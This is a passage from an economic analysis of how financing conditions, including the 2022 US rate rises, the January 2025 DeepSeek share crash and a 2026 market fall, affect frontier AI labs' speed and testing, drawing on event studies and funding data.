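If they are right, though, investors' losses are consistent with money having sped up the race. Between 1997 and 2002, investors put $880 billion into telecommunications and later lost more than half of it. Profits can collapse because firms have built too much and must compete fiercely for customers. Extra capital seems to have bought more output as well as raised prices, but each additional dollar bought less when everyone was spending at once.

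### Do firms cut corners when money is short?

The evidence on care, by contrast, suggests that firms take less of it when money is short. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, a 2016 article by Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, compared injury rates at American firms with the firms' finances. Firms with more debt had higher injury rates. Injuries also rose when cash flow worsened and fell when it improved. Training workers and maintaining machines cost money immediately, while the injuries they prevent might not happen for years, so a firm short of cash can be tempted to spend less on safety.

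Cohn and Wardlaw used several methods to separate the effect of money from other differences between firms, because a badly run firm might have both heavy debts and frequent accidents. A fall in cash flow can also come with a fall in orders, which changes how much work people do and how fast. Even so, the results are much closer to a test of the conduct link than anything in the research on patents.

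Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios studied American airlines in a 2013 article, *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* They measured quality by how often airlines lost bags and ran late. Airlines in financial distress provided worse quality and priced more aggressively, probably to bring in money quickly. Airlines in bankruptcy, where a court protects a company from its creditors while it reorganises, provided better quality than those in distress but not bankrupt.

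Some of this could be reverse causation, because an airline that keeps mishandling bags will lose customers. Late flights are also an inconvenience rather than a danger, and regulators check aircraft safety whatever an airline's finances. But the difference between distress and bankruptcy suggests that quality suffers most while a firm is struggling to avoid bankruptcy, and that it can recover once creditors are no longer pressing for payment.

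For an AI lab, the main cost of testing is often the delay. If a new model would bring in $20 million a day, another 30 days of testing would postpone $600 million of revenue. A lab with enough cash for two years can easily wait, but a lab that has to repay a loan next month may decide that it can't. Tighter money could therefore shorten testing time, contrary to the accelerant view. Theory predicts this survival pressure, but the evidence on injuries and lost bags doesn't prove that labs would respond in the same way.

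These results mainly show the harm done when firms have too little money, so they do not imply that more money always makes firms more careful. A lab that can already pay for all the testing it wants may do no more testing if it gets another $10 billion, or may use the money to chase a rival. Labs could be less careful both in a boom, when they race, and in a crash, when some are desperate for money. If so, a study that fitted a single straight line across all funding levels could find no effect.

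### Which results apply to frontier labs?

The sharp fall in venture capital after interest rate rises is probably the least useful figure for predicting what frontier labs would do. Venture funds decide which of thousands of small companies will exist, but the leading labs are already established and get money from public shareholders, lenders, suppliers and large technology companies. A fall in venture funding might prevent a new rival from appearing in five years without slowing today's frontier labs.

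Brown, Fazzari and Petersen's contrast between young and mature firms is more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic resemble the young firms in depending heavily on investors, but they are vastly larger and have fast-growing sales. Google DeepMind resembles a division of a mature firm. Its parent can keep paying for research when share prices fall, so we should expect tighter financing to affect it less than OpenAI. The parent might still cut back if customers stopped buying AI services, as large companies did in Ma and Zimmermann's data when demand weakened. A slowdown at Google DeepMind after a crash would therefore not prove that a shortage of money was the cause.

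It is less clear whether Hoberg and Phillips's results apply. Frontier AI has so few leading labs that it looks like a concentrated industry, and they found that financing booms in concentrated industries did not reliably lead to busts. Firms in such industries can usually keep prices up and take account of how their own investments affect the market. But the labs have been cutting prices quickly and taking the lead from one another every few weeks, which is how firms in a competitive industry behave. Hoberg and Phillips also think that firms over-invest partly because they know too little about their many rivals. This is less of a problem for the leading labs, because there are only five and they follow each other closely.

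The research on care needs the most adjustment when applied to AI. Injuries and lost bags are common enough for managers to notice when standards slip, and workers, customers and regulators complain about them. An AI model's worst failures might be very rare and might mostly harm people who have never paid for it. A lab could skip tests for such failures several times before anything went wrong, so it may be more tempted to save money this way than the airlines were to save on care. A lab with a rich parent company has less need to skip tests, unless the parent demands quick results.

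Finally, AI may be too large a change for these averages to describe. Ma and Zimmermann point out that electricity kept spreading through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computers spread during the high inflation and interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. They think tight money can reduce the scale of such a change without stopping it.

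## What can the interest-rate rises of 2022 show?

Frontier AI companies have already been through one sharp rise in interest rates. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations*, the US central bank's record of its rate changes, lists 11 increases between March 2022 and July 2023, totaling 5.25 percentage points. OpenAI released ChatGPT midway through these increases.

| Date | US policy rate | Event |
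|---|---|---|
| Early March 2022 | 0–0.25% | The last days of near-zero rates |
| April 2022 | 0.25–0.50% | Microsoft is preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI |
| 30 November 2022 | 3.75–4.00% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 23 January 2023 | 4.25–4.50% | Microsoft and OpenAI announce the investment |
| 14 March 2023 | 4.50–4.75% | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 27 July 2023 | 5.25–5.50% | The last increase takes effect |

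Venture investment in American start-ups fell from $348 billion in 2021 to $242.2 billion in 2022 and $170.6 billion in 2023, according to Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024). Ma and Zimmermann noted that the decline occurred in every major sector, while total US research spending kept growing.

OpenAI had no such trouble. OpenAI (2023) announced that Microsoft would invest several billion dollars over several years. Quartz (2026) puts the sum at $10 billion, on top of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. Microsoft (2023) also promised to build more supercomputers for OpenAI's research.

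### Why the rise in rates is not a clean experiment

The episode attracts researchers because AI did not cause it. The Federal Reserve told Congress in its *Monetary Policy Report* (2023) that it was raising rates because inflation was well above its 2 percent target and employers were still short of workers. It had already raised rates by 3.75 of the eventual 5.25 percentage points when ChatGPT came out, so optimism about chatbots can't explain those increases.

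But inflation also affects start-ups directly, through their costs and their customers' budgets. And venture funding had been unusually high in 2021. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the world total above $800 billion that year and links the peak to pandemic investments in areas such as remote work and telemedicine. Funding would probably have fallen somewhat as the pandemic eased, even if interest rates had stayed at zero.

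Investors can also act on a rate rise before it happens, just as labs can spend money before a funding round they expect. Investors who learn in January that rates will probably reach 3 percent by December can start paying less for start-ups right away.

Economists therefore look for the part of each decision that markets did not expect. *Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which measures how the prices of futures contracts change from 10 minutes before the Fed's statement to 20 minutes after it. These prices reflect the interest rates that traders expect over the next year, and little besides the statement is likely to move them in that half hour. If traders expected rates to average 3.00 percent before the statement and 3.05 percent after it, the surprise is roughly 0.05 percentage points, even if the Fed has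 just raised its rate by 0.75 percentage points.

The window also has to include the press conference that follows the statement. From March 2022, expected rates often rose after the statement and fell back during the press conference. If the statement adds 0.06 percentage points and the press conference removes 0.08, a researcher whose window ends before the press conference will record a tightening, even though expected rates fell by 0.02 points overall.

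Some surprises are also partly predictable from economic news that was public before the meeting. The San Francisco Fed's *Monetary Policy Surprises* includes a version of the data that removes the part predicted by six economic and financial variables. *A Reassessment of Monetary Policy Surprises and High-Frequency Identification* (Bauer and Swanson, 2022) found much larger effects of monetary policy on the economy than earlier studies had.

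The remaining surprises are very small. Between March 2022 and the end of 2024, the typical surprise (one standard deviation) across the statement and press conference was about 0.046 percentage points, twice as large as before. The Fed held 12 scheduled meetings from the first increase to the last. If the surprises at those meetings were unrelated to each other, they would typically add up to only about 0.16 points (0.046 × √12), in either direction. Ma and Zimmermann's estimate links a one-point shock to a 25 percent fall in venture investment, so 0.16 points would change venture funding by about 4 percent. Yet global venture funding fell by 24 percent in the last quarter of 2023 alone, according to TechNode Global. A 4 percent effect would be hard to detect among swings of that size, and its effect on the release dates of a few labs would be even harder to detect.

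The answer depends on how a shock is defined. Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, read the records of Fed meetings to find policy changes that were not a response to output or employment. Under this method, a decision to fight inflation while accepting slower growth counts as a shock, whether or not markets expected it. They concluded that the Fed had probably delivered a contractionary shock in 2022.

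*Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) instead compares the Fed's policy with the Taylor rule, a formula for setting interest rates according to inflation and the state of the economy. It finds that the Fed departed strongly from the rule after the pandemic and partly "looked through" the inflation, meaning that it reacted less than the rule prescribed. By that standard, interest rates were unusually low for the conditions. A researcher could therefore classify the same months as a tightening or a loosening, depending on the measure.

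### Why five times 25 percent is the wrong sum

Ma and Zimmermann's estimate can't simply be multiplied by the whole rise in rates. At 25 percent per point, a five-point rise would reduce venture investment by 125 percent, and it can't fall by more than 100 percent.

Part of the mistake is arithmetical, because the estimate describes a proportional change. Each percentage-point rise in interest rates removes a quarter of the funding that is left, so a five-point rise would cut funding by 76 percent, leaving 0.75⁵, or about 24 percent. American venture investment actually fell by 51 percent between 2021 and 2023.

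The larger mistake is to treat all five points as a shock, because Ma and Zimmermann estimated the effect of rate changes that the Fed's own forecasts did not explain, and most of the 2022 increase was a response to inflation. To account for the entire 51 percent fall, the shocks would have had to total about 2.5 points, about 15 times the 0.16 points that typical market surprises would produce. Market surprises differ from the shocks in the paper, because traders can foresee a decision that the Fed's forecasts don't explain. But a gap that wide suggests much of the fall had other causes or came from the expected part of the increase.

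Ma and Zimmermann think that expected interest-rate increases discourage investment in the same ways as unexpected ones. Unexpected increases make cause and effect easier to separate, but a researcher who studies only those may miss most of what higher rates did in 2022.

### AI start-ups against the rest

Comparing AI start-ups with other start-ups seems to avoid these difficulties, since both faced the same interest rates, inflation and end to the pandemic boom. Funding for the two groups moved together until ChatGPT was released. Funding for AI start-ups fell by 34 percent in 2022, from $69.7 billion to $45.8 billion, according to figures from the data firm CB Insights reported by TechNewsLit (2023). Fortune (2023), using data from another firm, Crunchbase, put the fall for all start-ups at 35 percent. Investors apparently did not spare AI start-ups in the first year of rising rates.

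Funding for AI start-ups and other start-ups diverged in 2023, but the size of the gap depends on which data firm's figures are used. Tech Brew's *AI is still a ray of hope in a dismal startup market* (2024) gives Crunchbase's totals for all start-ups and a 9 percent rise for AI, and Best of AI puts Crunchbase's AI total at close to $50 billion. Financial News (2026) gives the 2022 venture funding total from PitchBook, a third data firm, and AI's share in both years. Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley Startups Had Their Worst Funding Year Since 2019* gives PitchBook's 2023 total. Subtracting AI funding from each total gives the funding for other start-ups.

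| Data | AI start-ups, 2022 to 2023 | Other start-ups, 2022 to 2023 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunchbase | $46bn to $50bn (+9%) | $416bn to $235bn (−44%) | About 53 points |
| PitchBook | $121bn to $97bn (−20%) | $406bn to $249bn (−39%) | About 19 points |

Whether AI funding rose depends on the database. The OECD's figure for 2023, from another dataset, is $123.6 billion, about two and a half times Crunchbase's. The OECD identifies AI companies partly by keywords in their descriptions. After ChatGPT's release, a software company had good reason to add "AI" to its description, which could move it from the comparison group into the AI group.

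A few deals also account for much of the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection together raised $18 billion in 2023. Without that money, Crunchbase's AI total would have been about $32 billion, some 30 percent below the 2022 figure for the whole sector, so money was still getting scarcer for most AI start-ups. Leaving out the three companies' 2023 funding would also shrink the gap with other start-ups from 53 percentage points to about 13.

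Choosing a different comparison group changes the result again. TechNode Global reports that funding for Web3 start-ups, which build on the technology behind cryptocurrencies, fell by 73 percent, while funding for manufacturing and clean technology each fell by less than 20 percent. AI funding did better than Web3 funding by 82 percentage points, but better than clean-technology funding by less than 29. Web3 is probably the worst comparison, because cryptocurrency had its own crisis in 2022.

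Even better data would not let a comparison of AI with other start-ups in 2023 separate the effect of higher interest rates from the effect of ChatGPT, because ChatGPT raised expectations for AI alone. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, though private investment in AI as a whole declined, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). Private investment in AI rose by 22 percent in the United States, where the Fed's rate increases applied most directly, and fell by 44 percent in China.

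Ending the comparison in November 2022 would avoid the effects of ChatGPT's release but leave too little time for higher rates to take effect. Ma and Zimmermann found that venture investment took up to three years after a rate rise to reach its lowest point. Noy reports in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Impacts of Fed Policies* that Romer and Romer dated the monetary shock to the third quarter of 2022 and expected most of its effects on the economy from mid-2023 onwards. The AI boom was well under way by then.

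Even if ChatGPT had not been released, the comparison could show only whether AI funding was more or less sensitive to interest rates than funding in other sectors, not whether higher rates reduced it. If higher rates had cut funding by 30 percent for AI and non-AI companies alike, the estimated effect would be zero. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between sectors, since investors who moved money into AI took some of it from other start-ups. By 2023, AI companies were receiving a third of the money American start-ups raised.

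### Why the race carried on

The leading labs did not obviously slow down. The computing power for GPT-4 cost about $78 million, and that for Google's Gemini Ultra, announced later in 2023, cost about $191 million, according to The Lowdown Blog's *US Tech Industry Dominates As Gen AI Investment Octuples To $25.2 Billion* (2024). But GPT-4's unusually long testing period fell mostly while rates were rising, as we would expect if tight money made labs more careful. OpenAI also had no close rival to hurry it, which could explain the long testing too.

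If competition intensified while money was expensive, there are three plausible explanations. Capital may matter little to frontier labs, rich partners may have shielded them from the higher cost of money, or excitement about AI may have outweighed that cost.

Evidence from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft bears on all three. GeekWire reports that Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment in April 2022, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft went ahead even though rates rose by four percentage points before the companies announced the deal. The planning began seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the public excitement of 2023 can't have been the original motive, though Microsoft already knew OpenAI's technology well.

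Nadella also testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. This fits the view that capital mattered little, because more money would not have helped much if chips were the bottleneck. But he said other potential investors had turned down OpenAI in its early days, so without Microsoft, a shortage of money might have held the lab back.

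The expected profits were large enough to make interest rates a secondary concern. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM'* describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. Suppose the whole $92 billion would arrive after ten years or not at all. At a discount rate of 3 percent, it would be worth $68 billion today, and the investment would break even with a 19 percent chance of success. At 8.25 percent, it would be worth $42 billion, and breaking even would require a 31 percent chance. An investor who thought success more likely than not would invest at either rate, while one who put the chance at 25 percent would invest only at the lower rate. Higher rates could therefore stop doubtful investors without affecting Microsoft.

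The later fate of other AI companies is weak evidence that rich partners shielded some labs from tighter money. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) found that nine of the 14 leading generative AI start-ups of early 2024 had stalled two years later, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept raising money. But tighter money is unlikely to have stopped the nine, because the Fed did not raise rates in 2024 or 2025 and had cut them by 1.75 points by the end of 2025, while AI funding was booming. Rich partners may also have picked labs that were going to succeed anyway.

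To separate the explanations, we would need to know what labs planned in the eight months between the first rate increase and the release of ChatGPT, and how those plans changed afterwards.

| Explanation | Labs without a rich partner, March to November 2022 | Labs with a rich partner, same months | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital matters little | Keep their plans even if they raise less | Keep their plans | Speed up whether or not they raise more |
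| Rich partners shielded the labs | Cut chip orders and hiring | Keep their plans, on unchanged terms | Labs without partners speed up only once they find money |
| Expectations outweighed the cost of money | Cut chip orders and hiring | Cut back or accept worse terms | Both raise money more easily and speed up |

Even these patterns would need careful interpretation, because other things changed in 2022. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested in Anthropic, collapsed that November, and new US tax rules made research more expensive for many companies. The drafts of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI would be especially useful evidence. If Microsoft demanded a larger share of the profits as rates rose between April 2022 and January 2023, then OpenAI's funding did become more expensive, and the lab kept going anyway. If the terms stayed the same, OpenAI may never have faced tighter financing,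 and in that case we could not learn from its speed in 2023 how a lab behaves when money is short.

The sums involved have also grown. Microsoft's $10 billion would have paid for the computing power used in GPT-4's final training run more than 100 times over, although most of a lab's costs lie elsewhere. Labs that now rely on tens of billions of dollars in loans and share sales have much more to lose from a similar rise in rates.

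## What can the DeepSeek shock of January 2025 show?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, a single-day record, according to Insurance Journal. Investors were reacting to a new AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not to higher interest rates or poor financial results. For a few days it looked as if they might stop funding the AI boom, which makes the episode look like a useful test of what labs do when money gets scarce.

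The model was R1, which DeepSeek, a Chinese lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had released a week earlier for anyone to download. R1 was a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) judges the two roughly equal at mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, an early version of o1.

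### The $6 million model

Investors were also struck by how little DeepSeek seemed to have spent. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimated from the amount of data and the speed of the chips that the main part of the run cost about $5.3 million. DeepSeek later said the extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

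The $5.576 million excluded salaries, the price of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek acknowledged, earlier research and failed experiments. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though High-Flyer used some of them for trading.

A fairer comparison for V3's figure is the $78 million estimated for GPT-4's training compute, which leaves out the same costs. V3 cost about a fourteenth as much and came out 21 months later. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year, or about elevenfold over 21 months. By this rough measure, DeepSeek was only slightly ahead of the trend.

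Much of the news was also old. DeepSeek had published the V3 figure in December, and a month before R1 came out, Google had released a reasoning model that Patel and colleagues considered as good and cheaper to use. Share prices moved when investors started paying attention. Researchers at rival labs may well have read the V3 report weeks earlier, so a study comparing the labs' behaviour before and after 27 January could miss part of their response.

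DeepSeek's finances don't fit the capital-accelerant hypothesis well. Its parent company, High-Flyer, funded the lab with its own money because outside investors had shown little interest. DeepSeek evidently didn't need an investment boom to become a serious new competitor, although it did need a rich parent company.

### How much of the fall was specific to Nvidia?

Nvidia's shares would have fallen somewhat on any bad day for the market. Event studies of share prices therefore estimate an abnormal return, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that Morningstar's index of American shares fell by 1.45 percent that Monday. Suppose that Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the market. The expected return was then 2 × −1.45 = −2.9 percent, and the abnormal return was

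−17.0 − (−2.9) = −14.1 percentage points.

The assumed sensitivity makes little difference to the abnormal return, which would be −15.6 points with a sensitivity of 1 and −12.7 points with a sensitivity of 3.

A subtler problem is that Nvidia was a large part of the market index. If it made up 6 percent of the index, its fall took about 1 percentage point off the index, and the other shares fell only about 0.5 percent on average. Relative to those shares, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −16 percentage points.

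Investors mainly sold shares in companies that supply data centres. Vistra, which sells electricity, fell by 28 percent. Apple rose by 3.3 percent, and Meta, which trains frontier models and buys huge numbers of chips, rose by 1.9 percent.

The most detailed event study, a preliminary paper titled *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and adjusts returns for the market, company size and share price relative to assets. Among 3,474 American firms that use AI rather than supply it, those that had discussed generative AI with investors gained 1.2 percent relative to the others. The gain was larger for firms short of money, presumably because a free model helped them most. A separate group of 217 AI providers and hardware makers lost 4.6 percent on average. Most of them make computers or electronics, so the figure isn't an estimate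 for frontier labs.

Zhao's window also includes good news for the suppliers. Donald Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project in the same week as R1's release (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). The 4.6 percent figure may therefore understate the damage DeepSeek did.

Other studies also found losses but are harder to interpret. Alkhairi, Yulia and colleagues (2026), in *Deepseek’s Launch Market Reaction on American Techology Sector Issuers*, followed 11 large technology companies from ten days before the launch to ten days after it. They found negative abnormal returns even before the launch, which suggests that other news was affecting the shares or that their model set expected returns too high. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant fall in American chip shares.

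### Three pieces of news at once

All of these studies measure what investors thought. To test the hypothesis with this episode, we would also need to know which piece of news the labs were responding to. At least three arrived together: money invested in AI looked less likely to pay off, frontier models looked cheaper to build, and the leading labs had a new rival.

| News | Spending by labs | Release dates | Prices |
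|---|---|---|---|
| AI looks like a worse investment | Falls if investors withdraw | Later, unless a lab rushes to raise cash | Rise if investors were subsidising them |
| Frontier models are cheaper to build | Falls if labs keep the same goals, rises if they aim higher | Sooner | Fall |
| A new rival has appeared | Could rise or fall | Probably sooner | Fall |

The simple contest model shows why the effects on spending are uncertain. With five labs, halving the cost of effort doubles each lab's effort but leaves its spending at 16. Adding a sixth lab lowers each lab's spending to 13.9 but raises the total from 80 to 83. Real labs might instead spend more for fear of falling behind.

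Only the first piece of news is about financing. The other two could change the labs' speed directly, so R1 can't serve as an instrument for funding. DeepSeek had also published many of its methods, which Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to copy almost immediately.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shock cut a lab's funding by 10 units and that each unit of funding adds 0.2 to the lab's speed. The lost funding would slow the lab by 2. If the new rival and its published methods also sped the lab up by 5, its speed would rise by 3. A researcher using the shock as an instrument for funding would divide 3 by −10, get −0.3 instead of the true 0.2, and wrongly conclude that funding slows labs down.

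A later release helps separate the second piece of news from the third, at least in share prices. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which also came close to the best American models. But Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not claim to have trained the model unusually cheaply. Taboga compared the market's reactions to the two releases.

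| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab | No data | −35.1% |

When the news was mainly about a new rival, other labs lost the most and Nvidia lost far less. This fits Taboga's view that Nvidia's fall in 2025 came from the expectation that AI would need fewer chips. He does not treat the figures as causal estimates, because companies reported earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 the war with Iran had escalated again and investors were already revaluing chip companies.

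### What the companies did next

Over the following two weeks, the companies building data centres increased their spending plans. If investors' fears had spread to them, we would expect smaller plans.

| Company | Capital spending in 2024 | Plan for 2025 | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $39.2 billion | Up to $65 billion | 24 January |
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | $75 billion | First week of February |
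| Amazon | $83 billion | More than $100 billion | 6 February |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*, and those for Amazon from UBS's *CIO maintains a positive view on the investment case*. Microsoft kept to $80 billion for its financial year, which was already more than half over. The combined total of $325 billion comes from the title of TechCentral's *DeepSeek fails to deter $325-billion gamble of the century* (2025).

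Growth since 2024 is a poor guide to DeepSeek's effect because the four companies' spending had already risen by 63 percent in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Analysts' expectations are a better baseline for judging the companies' plans. UBS reported that Alphabet's plan was almost 30 percent above expectations, which implies that analysts had expected about $58 billion.

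Meta's plan was also nearly $10 billion above expectations, but UBS's *Tech stocks slide on DeepSeek concerns* notes that Meta announced it on the Friday before the crash. It would therefore count as a response to DeepSeek only if a researcher dated the shock to R1's release rather than to the crash.

The companies went on to spend even more than they had planned. In February 2026, Alphabet said it would double its capital spending to nearly $185 billion (Angelo, 2026, *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors*). That implies it had spent about $92 billion in 2025, more than the $75 billion it had planned.

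Nadella told analysts that Microsoft needed to keep spending to overcome a shortage of capacity, and that demand would grow as AI became more efficient, according to Bizcommunity's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*. Economists call this second effect the Jevons paradox, the tendency for total consumption of a resource to rise as people use it more efficiently. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also dismissed the idea that cheaper models would reduce spending.

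Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was less certain. He still expected heavy investment to be an advantage but thought it was too early to tell how DeepSeek would affect spending, according to Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*. All of these executives had already committed billions of dollars and had good reason to defend the decision. But later demand supported Nadella's view. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Taboga estimates that weekly use of the leading American labs' closed models grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, although their share of total use fell from 64 to 23 percent.

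Investors changed their minds quickly too. Nvidia's shares recovered part of their loss the next day, and a year later they were 58 percent above their level after the crash, according to Insurance Journal's figures. Because the shares had fallen 17 percent in the crash, that put them about 31 percent above their level before it.

### Did money get harder to raise?

Nvidia's shareholders lost $589 billion on paper, but this didn't reduce any lab's cash. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay for most of their 2025 spending from profits, so a few days of falling technology share prices hardly affected how much they could spend.

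OpenAI and Anthropic were more exposed because they depended on investors. But a lower valuation mainly means that a lab must give investors a larger share of the company to raise the same amount, and it can still buy the same chips. A lab worth $100 billion that raises $10 billion gives up 9.1 percent, or 10.8 percent if its valuation first drops by 17 percent, as Nvidia's did. The drop would matter much more if investors refused to buy shares at any reasonable price.

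There is little sign that the crash made it harder for the two labs to raise money. *Full Steam Ahead for American A.I. Giants Even as China’s DeepSeek Looms* reports that, days after the crash, SoftBank was in talks to put billions more into OpenAI. The deal was not yet complete, and SoftBank might have asked for better terms than it would have accepted a month earlier. But the BIS found that financial conditions eased over 2025 as a whole, and both labs kept raising money.

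Borrowing may have become slightly more expensive, if R1 raised long-term bond yields by the 0.1 percentage points that Björkegren found for open models. In some of his tests, that rise was hard to distinguish from the existing trend, and it is much smaller than the 2.75-point gap within Anthropic's later chip loan.

Financing therefore probably didn't tighten much for any American frontier lab, so the episode is almost useless for estimating the effect of tighter financing. It does show that AI share prices can fall sharply without making it much harder for labs to raise money, at least when the fall is brief. A longer fall could make it harder, because more labs would need to raise money before prices recovered.

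### Faster labs, lower valuations

The clearest responses to DeepSeek came from OpenAI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI cut its prices twice within days and released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January in response to R1. The price cuts are what we would expect of a company facing a cheaper rival. The launch is weaker evidence of a response, because OpenAI had already shown o3 in December and was probably going to release the smaller version soon anyway. OpenAI later released models that anyone could download, which Taboga sees as part of the American response to Chinese competition.

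There is even less evidence on whether DeepSeek made companies less careful. The report that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days appeared in April 2025, less than three months after R1. Pressure from DeepSeek could have contributed, but so could pressure from Google or Anthropic, and nobody has published the testing dates that would show when the cuts began.

Taboga also describes rapid releases by American companies after Kimi K3. Anthropic, for example, launched Opus 5 eight days later. The timing is weak evidence that Kimi K3 prompted the launch, because Anthropic was then releasing a model about every 21 days. If its launches had been evenly spaced, the chance of a launch in the eight days after a randomly chosen date would have been 38 percent.

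Even so, both episodes show how news of a rival could lower the value of AI companies while giving labs a reason to hurry. Someone who saw labs speed up after a fall in share prices might conclude that scarce money makes them race harder, even though news of the rival had caused both. To find out whether R1 brought any launches forward, we would need the labs' internal schedules from before its release, and preferably from before the V3 report in December.

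## What can the market fall of autumn 2026 show?

In August 2026, lenders still seemed eager to finance AI. Epoch AI counted nearly $50 billion of debt funding Anthropic's building programme, and so thought financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Even the part of the chip loan without Broadcom's guarantee had found lenders, at 8.5 percent interest compared with 5.75 percent for the guaranteed part. At Lake Mariner, one of the five data-centre sites, the project's debt carried 7.75 percent interest even though Google had promised to cover some of the rent if the tenant stopped paying.

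Over the next three months, bond investors demanded better terms, several data-centre companies shelved share sales, and AI share prices fell sharply. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed parts of their work. This slowing may not be connected to the financial events, since both labs gave safety as their reason and some of it began before share prices fell.

Epoch AI's conclusion may have been right about the plans that existed in August but not about later ones. Broadcom and the lenders behind Anthropic's chip loan want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts of computing power for several labs by 2028. Anthropic's first gigawatt or so of chips cost about $35 billion, so 20 gigawatts at that price would cost close to $700 billion, excluding buildings. Broadcom could already owe up to $29 billion if Anthropic defaults on the first loan, and guaranteeing 20 times that amount would be harder.

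### How much harder was it to raise money?

The S&P 500 index of large American companies reached a record high on 6 October. Between then and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 39 percent and Intel's fell 50 percent, according to *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This fall lasted much longer than the one after DeepSeek's R1, when Nvidia began to recover the next day.

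Some of the bad news had little to do with the labs' ability to raise money. *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026) mentions a short seller's accusations against the chip company AMD, worries about tighter controls on chip exports to China, and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chip shares are therefore a poor measure of the labs' financing.

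Borrowing had started to get harder before share prices peaked. In late September, companies connected with AI were paying about 1.15 percentage points more than the US government to borrow, compared with 0.78 points for financially sound companies in general, according to KSL's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt*, a Reuters report. The 0.37-point difference adds $37 million a year to the cost of borrowing $10 billion, a small sum for Alphabet or Amazon that would hardly justify cancelling a data centre.

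The investors Reuters interviewed wanted higher rates because the big technology companies were selling too many bonds, and some investors were close to their limits on lending to a single company. They were not worried about default. The AI build-out was making its own financing more expensive. A researcher who saw borrowing costs and spending rise together might conclude that higher borrowing costs speed up the race, when the spending had in fact pushed up those costs.

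Developers that build data centres for the labs and technology companies had a harder time borrowing. 董 (Dong) looked at sales of high-yield bonds, which pay more because they are riskier, in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. All four data-centre deals since July had sold at a discount, compared with three of ten in the previous year. CleanSpark, which is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount cost it $34.5 million, on top of interest at 7.875 percent, and it had to promise to repay the debt in stages.

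Dong also reported that three large banks had become more careful about data-centre loans, but that nobody had yet withdrawn a major debt deal. A fund manager at Manulife said that many developers were racing to get capacity running and cared less about borrowing costs. If he was right, higher rates had reduced the developers' profits without slowing them down.

Share sales suffered more. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company that Nvidia supports, withdrew its listing on 8 October. Within about a week, the data-centre operator AirTrunk and the Philippine company Vitro also postponed their listings until 2027, as 杨 (Yang) reports in *黑石AirTrunk推迟15亿美元REIT IPO*. SB Energy, a SoftBank company developing sites for OpenAI and Anthropic, had suspended its share sale on 22 September.

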